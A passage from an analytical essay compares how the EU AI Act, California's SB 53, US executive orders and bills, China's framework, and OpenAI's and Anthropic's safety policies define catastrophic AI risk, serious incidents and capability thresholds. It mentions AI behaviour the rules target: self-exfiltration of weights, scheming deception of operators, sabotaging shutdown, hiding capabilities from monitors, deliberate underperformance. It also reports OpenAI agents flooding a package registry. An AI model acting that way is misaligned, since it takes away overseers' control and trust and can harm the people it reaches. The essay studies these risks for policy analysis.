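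In the earlier notation, the Act's text covers H, with a low threshold for harm, while the Commission's reading covers H ∪ P, where P is the set of serious cybersecurity breaches. In practice, a signatory of the EU Code would have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if nobody had been hurt, whereas the state laws' category for stolen weights requires an injury or death.

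### The literal and purposive readings

A literal reading would leave Article 55's reporting duty with little or no effect, because a model by itself is not an AI system. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless, so the Commission has good legal grounds for applying the definition to models. Its addition of cybersecurity breaches is easier to challenge.

A literal reading counts against that addition, because the legislature listed four results and a breach is not one of them. Legislators were clearly aware of cybersecurity, since Article 55 requires providers to protect their models, but they did not make every serious failure of that protection reportable. Providers also face large fines, so they should be able to work out their duties from the Act itself.

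The Institute for Law & AI favours a purposive reading, which interprets the words in light of what the law is meant to achieve. Incident reports are meant to help the AI Office identify systemic risks and to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know. A definition that excluded many serious cyberattacks would undermine those aims. The Court of Justice considers a provision's context and objectives as well as its wording. The Institute adds that the Code, which emerged from consultation with many groups, calls for purposive interpretation.

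The argument from the aims of reporting is persuasive, but the argument from the Code is weaker. The Code calls for purposive interpretation of its own commitments, and the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A court could accept that signatories have promised to report breaches and still find that the Act does not require other providers to do so.

It is also not entirely clear which breaches the Commission means. A breach "related to the model" could be an attack on the model, an attack by the model, or both. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the reference to "(self-)exfiltration" shows that a model can be the attacker. This does not quite prove the point, because a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage is still breaching its developer's security. The Code gives better support for including attacks by the model, since its reporting duty applies when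 the model's involvement "led to" a serious breach, and it lists cyber offence among the specified risks. Neither document defines how bad a breach must be to count as "serious".

The Institute would go further and require reports when any of the Code's other specified risks occurs or materially increases, as well as reports of some near misses. A model found to give novices much better help with a pathogen might then be reportable before anyone used it. The Institute thinks the Act could already cover such cases, but this reading is the hardest to reconcile with a list of completed harms. The Institute recommends that the AI Office clarify the matter in amended guidelines.

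The duty also depends on whether the Act applies to the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and the Code requires signatories to manage risks during development. It is less certain what a provider must report about a model it uses only internally and never intends to sell. SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering a developer's internal use.

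### Enforcement and amendments by late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

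The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made what it calls targeted changes to the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it narrows the definition of a "safety component", relaxes the duty to train staff in AI and bans certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model. The AI Office may therefore supervise both a chatbot and its model, so the division between them is less of an obstacle to oversight.

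The amendment does not appear to have changed the definition of systemic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, writing after the amendment was adopted, still describes the definition of a serious incident as applying only to AI systems. The uncertainty may already have affected reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face but did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

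## US federal and Chinese instruments

Congress has not passed a law comparable to California's or the EU's, so federal definitions come from executive orders and bills that may never pass. Most name dangerous abilities or behaviour without stating how much harm must follow. China's official documents on AI risk take a similar approach.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, before California's legislature had begun work on SB 1047. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that shows "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A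 model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gives three examples of how such tasks could pose a risk:

- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in many targets
- by permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

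The order's only severity threshold is the word "serious", and the phrase "such as" leaves its list of examples open. SB 53's pathways resemble these examples, but California closed the list, added some crimes and set numerical thresholds. The weapons tests also differ. A model that saves a trained chemist months of work but does not help an amateur can give "expert-level assistance" under SB 53, but it does not match the order's example, which concerns help to non-experts.

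The order classified models, so a model could qualify as soon as its training ended, even if nobody ever misused it. The definition applied even to models with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The European Commission later took the same view of safeguards under the AI Act.

Even with an open list, the definition fits the grid blackout badly. It covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks, and all three examples concern abilities that are dangerous when the model succeeds, but the grid model killed people by performing badly. One could still argue that running a power grid is a task that poses a serious risk, so any model capable enough to be used for it qualifies.

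Developers of these models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

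### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their central term, "adverse AI incident", has no number in its definition and does not require harm to occur. An incident qualifies if it involves any of the following:

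- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organisation or other adversary of the government will weaponise the system
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming behaviour, meaning an AI system's deception of its designers or operators
- an attempt at any of these

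The blackout easily qualifies as a threat to critical infrastructure, regardless of the model's mental state. It would qualify even if power had returned before anyone was hurt.

The item on liberties, competition and labour markets extends the definition to slower harms, which the state laws leave out. But it awkwardly joins the three with "and", so a developer could argue that the item applies only if all three are harmed, although the sponsors presumably meant any one. The word "incident" is also a poor fit for a decline in wages that takes years and has many AI systems among its causes.

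The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is the broadest part of the bill. It covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator has set a limit of 100 meets that definition. A service that handles a billion requests a day and ignores an instruction in one of every 10,000 would produce 100,000 loss-of-control scenarios daily. The last of the definition's seven items covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters had serious misbehaviour in mind throughout, but the other six items do not mention harm.

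This breadth would do little harm in the bill as written, because the definition mainly sets what government testers look for. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and collect data on how likely each is to cause adverse incidents. A developer would have to take part before deploying its model, or pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not ban models that test badly. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), valued the "situational awareness" that the programme could give the government, and a long list of worrying behaviours suits that purpose.

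The list would suit a licensing system much less, because hardly any model could pass if a licence required the absence of adverse AI incidents. The Department would have to recommend a permanent form of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns only the danger from models' cyber capabilities. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if these capabilities reach a threshold in a classified benchmarking process. The Director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials.

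The order contains no public criteria for what counts as a "covered frontier model". It gives no score, list of tests or amount of harm, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it does not define the term. Agencies had until 1 August to develop the benchmarks. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, but outsiders cannot check the answer.

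A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered, although it would have matched the first example in Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

The designation leads only to a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

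There are reasonable grounds for secrecy, since a published cyber benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models for the test. But a company regulated by California can at least read the words "more than 50 people" and dispute their meaning in court. The government's actions are also not limited to the designation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

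### Federal bills of 2026

The main federal bill that defines catastrophic risk is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It copies SB 53's combined definition, with the same thresholds and single-incident rule and nearly the same pathways. The blackout probably falls outside this definition too, for the same reasons.

The bill's weapons pathway adds "cyber weapon" to SB 53's CBRN list and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". SB 53 does not cover a $3 billion theft that a gang supervises throughout. The bill could cover it if a model helped to build the malware and the malware counts as a "cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define. A developer might argue that help from a chatbot anyone can use is publicly available and so falls outside the pathway. However, the bill's exclusion for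 public information covers only information available from sources other than foundation models, which suggests that the drafters did not intend that reading.

The FRONTIER Act also drops the injury requirements that California attaches to two types of reportable incident. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The bill therefore uses a combined definition for risk and a pathway-based one for much of its incident reporting.

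The bill then uses "catastrophic risk" in a balancing test. Licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers have reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This resembles an expected-harm test, except that only dangers above the threshold count.

The definition would also limit an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other means, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary probably could not use this power against an AI system that was about to cause a deadly blackout by mistake.

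The bill has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, when all bills that have not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

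The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, uses an either/or definition. A "covered incident" is any of these events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
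- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage

In the earlier notation, this is P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃ ∪ (H ∩ U), where U is the set of events caused by unintended conduct. The blackout is in H ∩ U, since 80 people died and nobody intended the system to misjudge demand. "Economic damage" is also wider than California's property test, so $2 billion of lost sales at a closed port would count. A chemical attack that a model helped to plan is a less certain case. The developer presumably didn't intend the model to help, but someone would have to decide whether the model's answers or the attacker's actions caused the deaths.

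The bill would give developers 15 days to report a covered incident and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. Its exclusion for structured testing is relevant to the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. The bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

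Moran also wrote the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which sets no numerical threshold for harm. Developers would have seven days to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, thefts and credible attempted thefts of model weights, and certain dangerous capabilities. These capabilities include help with explosives as well as CBRN weapons, so the bill could cover a model that helps with a truck bomb, which SB 53 does not. For most capabilities, the threshold is a "serious" risk to national security or public safety.

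This bill also defines near misses unusually carefully. A developer must report a narrowly avoided incident only if something other than its own safeguards prevented the harm. For example, it must report a case where its model gives a would-be poisoner a working recipe and the plot fails because the poisoner loses interest, but not one where a filter blocks the recipe. The bill generally bars governments from using the reports to regulate or penalise the developer, which gives companies less reason to interpret the categories narrowly.

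The heaviest penalties come with a definition based on capability alone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and whether they were liable could depend on how many domains count as a "broad range".

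| Text | What the definition names | Harm figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Dangerous capabilities, open list | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Incidents, behaviours and slower harms | None | Senate bill |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | None public | In force, voluntary framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Three pathways, closed list | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | House bill |
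| AI Kill Switch Act | Three behaviours, or unintended harm | Ten deaths or $100 million, for unintended harm only | House bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Behaviours, capabilities, thefts and near misses | None | House bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | General or disempowering capabilities | None | Introduced in both chambers |

### China's framework and emergency law

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024, described weapons and cyber risks in language very close to that of Biden's order. It warned that AI could greatly lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it added missiles to that list. It also warned that AI could be used to attack a wide range of targets by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

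Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, from September 2025, keeps weapons knowledge among its main concerns, including the danger that terrorists could obtain it through a model. Its description of loss of control is more dramatic than those in the American texts: AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power. The framework grades risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use, with no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. It is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

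China's binding texts are more general. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for monitoring and assessing AI risks but do not define an AI catastrophe. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI safety among the matters officials must prepare for.

China uses numerical harm thresholds elsewhere. Under a 2007 regulation on workplace and industrial accidents, the most serious grade begins at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct losses. An explosion that killed 80 people at a chemical plant would fall in that grade whether a worker or an AI controller had opened the wrong valve. The blackout is harder to classify, because people who freeze at home may not be victims of an industrial accident.

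### Capabilities without a harm figure

If a legal definition names only capabilities, a regulator can act on test results before anyone is hurt. A laboratory can measure how often a model helps untrained volunteers complete one step in making a toxin, but not the chance that more than 50 people will die, because that also depends on how many people want to attack, how soon the police find them and the wind direction. A capability-based definition also avoids the odd result of a 50-death threshold, which excludes a probable attack that would kill 40 people.

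Without a number, however, officials have to separate grave dangers from minor ones by interpreting words such as "serious" and "powerful". Those interpretations can go out of date. Once every leading model can find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, the cyber example in the 2023 order no longer distinguishes the most dangerous models from the rest. The regulator must then keep raising the standard, whereas a threshold of 50 deaths does not need to change as models improve.

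A list of capabilities is also likely to miss disasters caused by incompetence. Under Moran's reporting bill, a grid model that tried to resist a software update would have to be reported within seven days, even if it hurt nobody. A model that killed 80 people by mistake would probably not have to be reported unless the Secretary of Commerce had already added a category for it. Lieu's bill avoids this by adding a casualty test to its list of behaviours, but its supporters then have to justify setting the threshold at ten.

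## OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks

SB 53 sets how many victims make a catastrophe but leaves each developer to work out which models could cause one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been writing their own rules on this since 2023. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

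OpenAI and Anthropic now each use one definition of catastrophe for regulators and another for their own decisions. The second concerns disasters far larger than the minimum set by the state laws.

### Severe harm and the risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's main safety document is its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, covered any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version, which still appears to be in force, replaced "many" with a rough number, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that its safeguards also address smaller harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

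This definition is outcome-based, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI tests for. The company tracks a capability only if the danger from it meets all five criteria listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*:

- **Plausible:** there is a believable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
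- **Novel:** people could not already do the same thing, on the same scale or as cheaply, without frontier AI.
- **Immediate or irreversible:** the harm strikes at once, or nobody can undo it.

The grid blackout does not meet the severity criterion, because 80 deaths are too few. Even if a national grid failed for weeks and thousands of people died, OpenAI could decide that the danger was not novel, because human operators have always been able to misjudge demand. A slow fall in wages would probably not meet the last criterion.

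Three categories currently pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the earlier notation, the framework starts from H but covers only H ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃), although OpenAI can add a category at any time. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, five more areas, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests, are research topics for which the company is still developing threat models and evaluations. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

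In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. The objection is strongest against the second criterion, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody has devised a test for it. The hardest capabilities to measure may include some of the most worrying, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do. OpenAI's research topics partly answer this objection, but they do not trigger safeguards as the tracked categories do.

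### High and Critical capability

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for regulators, gives the fullest recent descriptions. Its Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical.

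| Category | High (Tier 2) | Critical (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |

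None of these descriptions specifies a number of deaths. OpenAI assumes that a model with a described ability could lead to severe harm, and then tests models for that ability.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids a problem with the EU's definition of systemic risk, under which a danger might no longer count as systemic once older models pose it too. If earlier chatbots can already guide a novice through making a toxin, a new one that does the same still reaches OpenAI's threshold.

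### Astra and the revisions of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical level to Astra, a model it had not yet released. After several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It did not need proof that Astra had reached the threshold.

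Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to Astra and to the July incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Work with Astra now required the strictest isolation from the internet and other networks, and automated monitors had to check all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

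These changes shift the framework's focus from release to training. They also add a trigger that doesn't refer to harm. OpenAI requires the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of any model "of Sol capability or higher", Sol being one of its earlier models. Staff can apply that rule without deciding whether a model could kill thousands of people, but the rule works only while Sol remains a sensible point of comparison.

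OpenAI also said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would do this with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called these an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify them. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

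Under a capability threshold, a low test score can end the inquiry, but a safety case also requires the developer to explain why the score is believable and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer still needs a definition of catastrophe to specify which risk the argument is about.

### OpenAI's second definition

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

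OpenAI's governance framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The figures come from California's SB 53, which counts serious injuries along with deaths, while OpenAI's example mentions only deaths. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the word "including" means the example is not exhaustive, and OpenAI separately promises to manage catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

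OpenAI then lists four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the EU's four specified risks, and OpenAI fits California's pathways inside them. Loss of control, for example, includes both evading a developer's or user's controls and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The cyber category covers help for human attackers, which SB 53 leaves out. Combining the two lists gives OpenAI a broader set of pathways than California requires.

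OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but this framework covers it as harmful manipulation because the EU's Code requires it. OpenAI sets no tiers for this risk and calls its approach exploratory, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable, since an influence operation depends on how thousands of accounts behave together. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI may have supplied them in the fuller document that goes to the EU's AI Office, since this framework is only a public summary of that document.

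### How Anthropic's definition changed

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined catastrophic risks in terms close to OpenAI's current definition. It described them as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. That last condition was stricter than SB 53's "materially contribute" standard. An attack might not have counted if the terrorists would probably have succeeded without the model, even if the model saved them six months.

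Anthropic's current definition of catastrophic risk has no figures. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the term covers the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning" and not as any statute defines it. A chemical attack that killed 2,000 people would have matched the 2023 examples, but it probably would not destabilise global systems.

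According to the same footnote, "separate compliance frameworks" address SB 53 and similar laws. Anthropic published one for California, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more than the definition has. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when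 it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biology and AI research

The RSP has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them. This threshold resembles OpenAI's High level.

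The higher threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place through the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the harm it has in mind as an event at least as bad as COVID-19. That pandemic killed at least seven million people, about 140,000 times the number in SB 53.

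Anthropic's threshold for AI research names no disaster of its own. The concern is that automated research could improve models so fast that all the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible main cause.

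"Doubled" means that two years of normal progress happen in one. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so that effective scale grows 9 times (3 × 3). At double speed, it would grow 81 times in a year (9 × 9), not 18.

The July revision addressed the case in which AI speeds up progress but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if other obstacles slowed progress to threefold a year and AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold, the AI would have doubled the speed of progress, because two years at the slower rate would also produce a ninefold gain. The threshold would still not be met, because the overall pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and it reasons that a trend that is merely holding steady may continue to do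 so. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. This threshold would not cover the grid blackout either, because an error in estimating demand is not sabotage.

### Fifty people and thousands

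| Document | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, as an example | $1 billion of property damage or loss, as an example |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
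| Anthropic's RSP | No general figure; COVID-19 for new weapons | None |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's casualty threshold is about 40 times the one in California's SB 53. Its financial threshold is at least 200 times higher, although "economic damage" includes lost business that SB 53 may not count. A nerve agent attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not a severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

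OpenAI uses practically the same capability levels in both of its documents, even though their definitions are so different. A model that helps novices make known biological or chemical threats is rated High in one and Tier 2 in the other, whether the disaster being considered would kill 51 people or 5,000. The severity figure helps OpenAI decide which subjects to list, but it has little influence on where the company sets the capability levels within each subject.

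This is partly because nobody knows how to design a test that separates the two. A small release of a toxin requires much the same knowledge as a large one, and the number of victims may depend on a building's ventilation.

### From a biology test to a death toll

A developer may want to know whether a new model could help a science graduate make a known pathogen. The developer cannot ask volunteers to try, so it has to reason from safer experiments. The table shows which parts of that reasoning rest on measurement and which rest on judgement.

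| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choose an attacker and the obstacles that normally stop such a person | Judgement, with advice from experts |
| Score the model on substitute tasks, such as explaining why a harmless experiment failed | Measurement |
| Decide which score is worrying | Judgement, made in advance |
| Infer that the model would give real help in a laboratory | Some measurement, from expert testing and trials, but mostly judgement |
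| Decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold | Judgement on all the evidence |
| Assume that a model above the threshold could lead to mass deaths | Judgement about attackers, defences and luck |

OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that its automated evaluations "measure proxies" for risk. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company then considers testing by human experts, outside consultations and expensive third-party evaluations, and reaches a "holistic judgment".

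The last step is the longest. Let n be the number of groups that would attempt an attack in a year, u the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success, and q the chance that a successful attack kills enough people to count. When the result is small, the added yearly probability of a catastrophe is roughly

n × u × q.

If 20 groups would attempt an attack in a given year, the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, and half of successful attacks would kill more than 50 people, the added probability is 20 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5% a year. If only one successful attack in ten would kill thousands, the added probability of OpenAI's larger disaster is 1% a year. These inputs are all invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate them much better. Capability tests provide evidence only about u, the increase in each group's chance of success.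 If the true number of groups is two, both probabilities fall by a factor of ten, but the model's test scores stay the same.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold a developer could set. A risk threshold limits the final outcome, for instance by allowing at most a 1% yearly chance of a given disaster. A capability threshold limits what the model can do, which is closer to limiting u. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

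In the example, a company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of more than 50 deaths would need stronger safeguards for any model that raised a group's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points (0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.5) = 0.001). The calculation is crude, but outsiders could see its assumptions and dispute them.

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on capability thresholds, as Koessler and her co-authors advise, but neither framework states what probability of disaster the company would accept. OpenAI's severe-harm figure gives the size of the disaster, but a risk threshold also needs a probability. The missing probability also matters when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

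### Do thresholds imply too much confidence?

Critics doubt that developers know where danger begins, can tell whether a model has reached that point, or have safeguards that will work if it has, though a named threshold can give the impression that all three are true. Mowshowitz, for example, disagrees with what he takes to be OpenAI's assumption that ordinary layers of safeguards will be enough for High capability and probably for Critical capability too.

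Anthropic's record supports some of these doubts. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Omitting these techniques can make a model look safer than it is. The original policy had also required a safety margin in testing, so that the company would be warned well before a model became dangerous, but the company found that it could not confidently predict the size of that margin. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

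A developer doesn't need to know exactly where a model stands relative to a threshold if it applies the stronger safeguards whenever it cannot show that the model is below it. OpenAI did this with Astra, and it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Since 2024, Anthropic has likewise required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying only on tests fixed in advance.

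This approach works well for deciding when to add safeguards but does less to show that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic found it too rigid to list the exact safeguards that future models will need, so it now asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

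Caution also has a practical limit. If developers can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they will treat every new model as having crossed it, and the threshold will no longer help them distinguish between models. They will then need a higher threshold, which will have the same problems.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Until January 2026, a vague commitment in a voluntary safety framework exposed a company to little more than embarrassment. That month, SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the first public dispute came within weeks.

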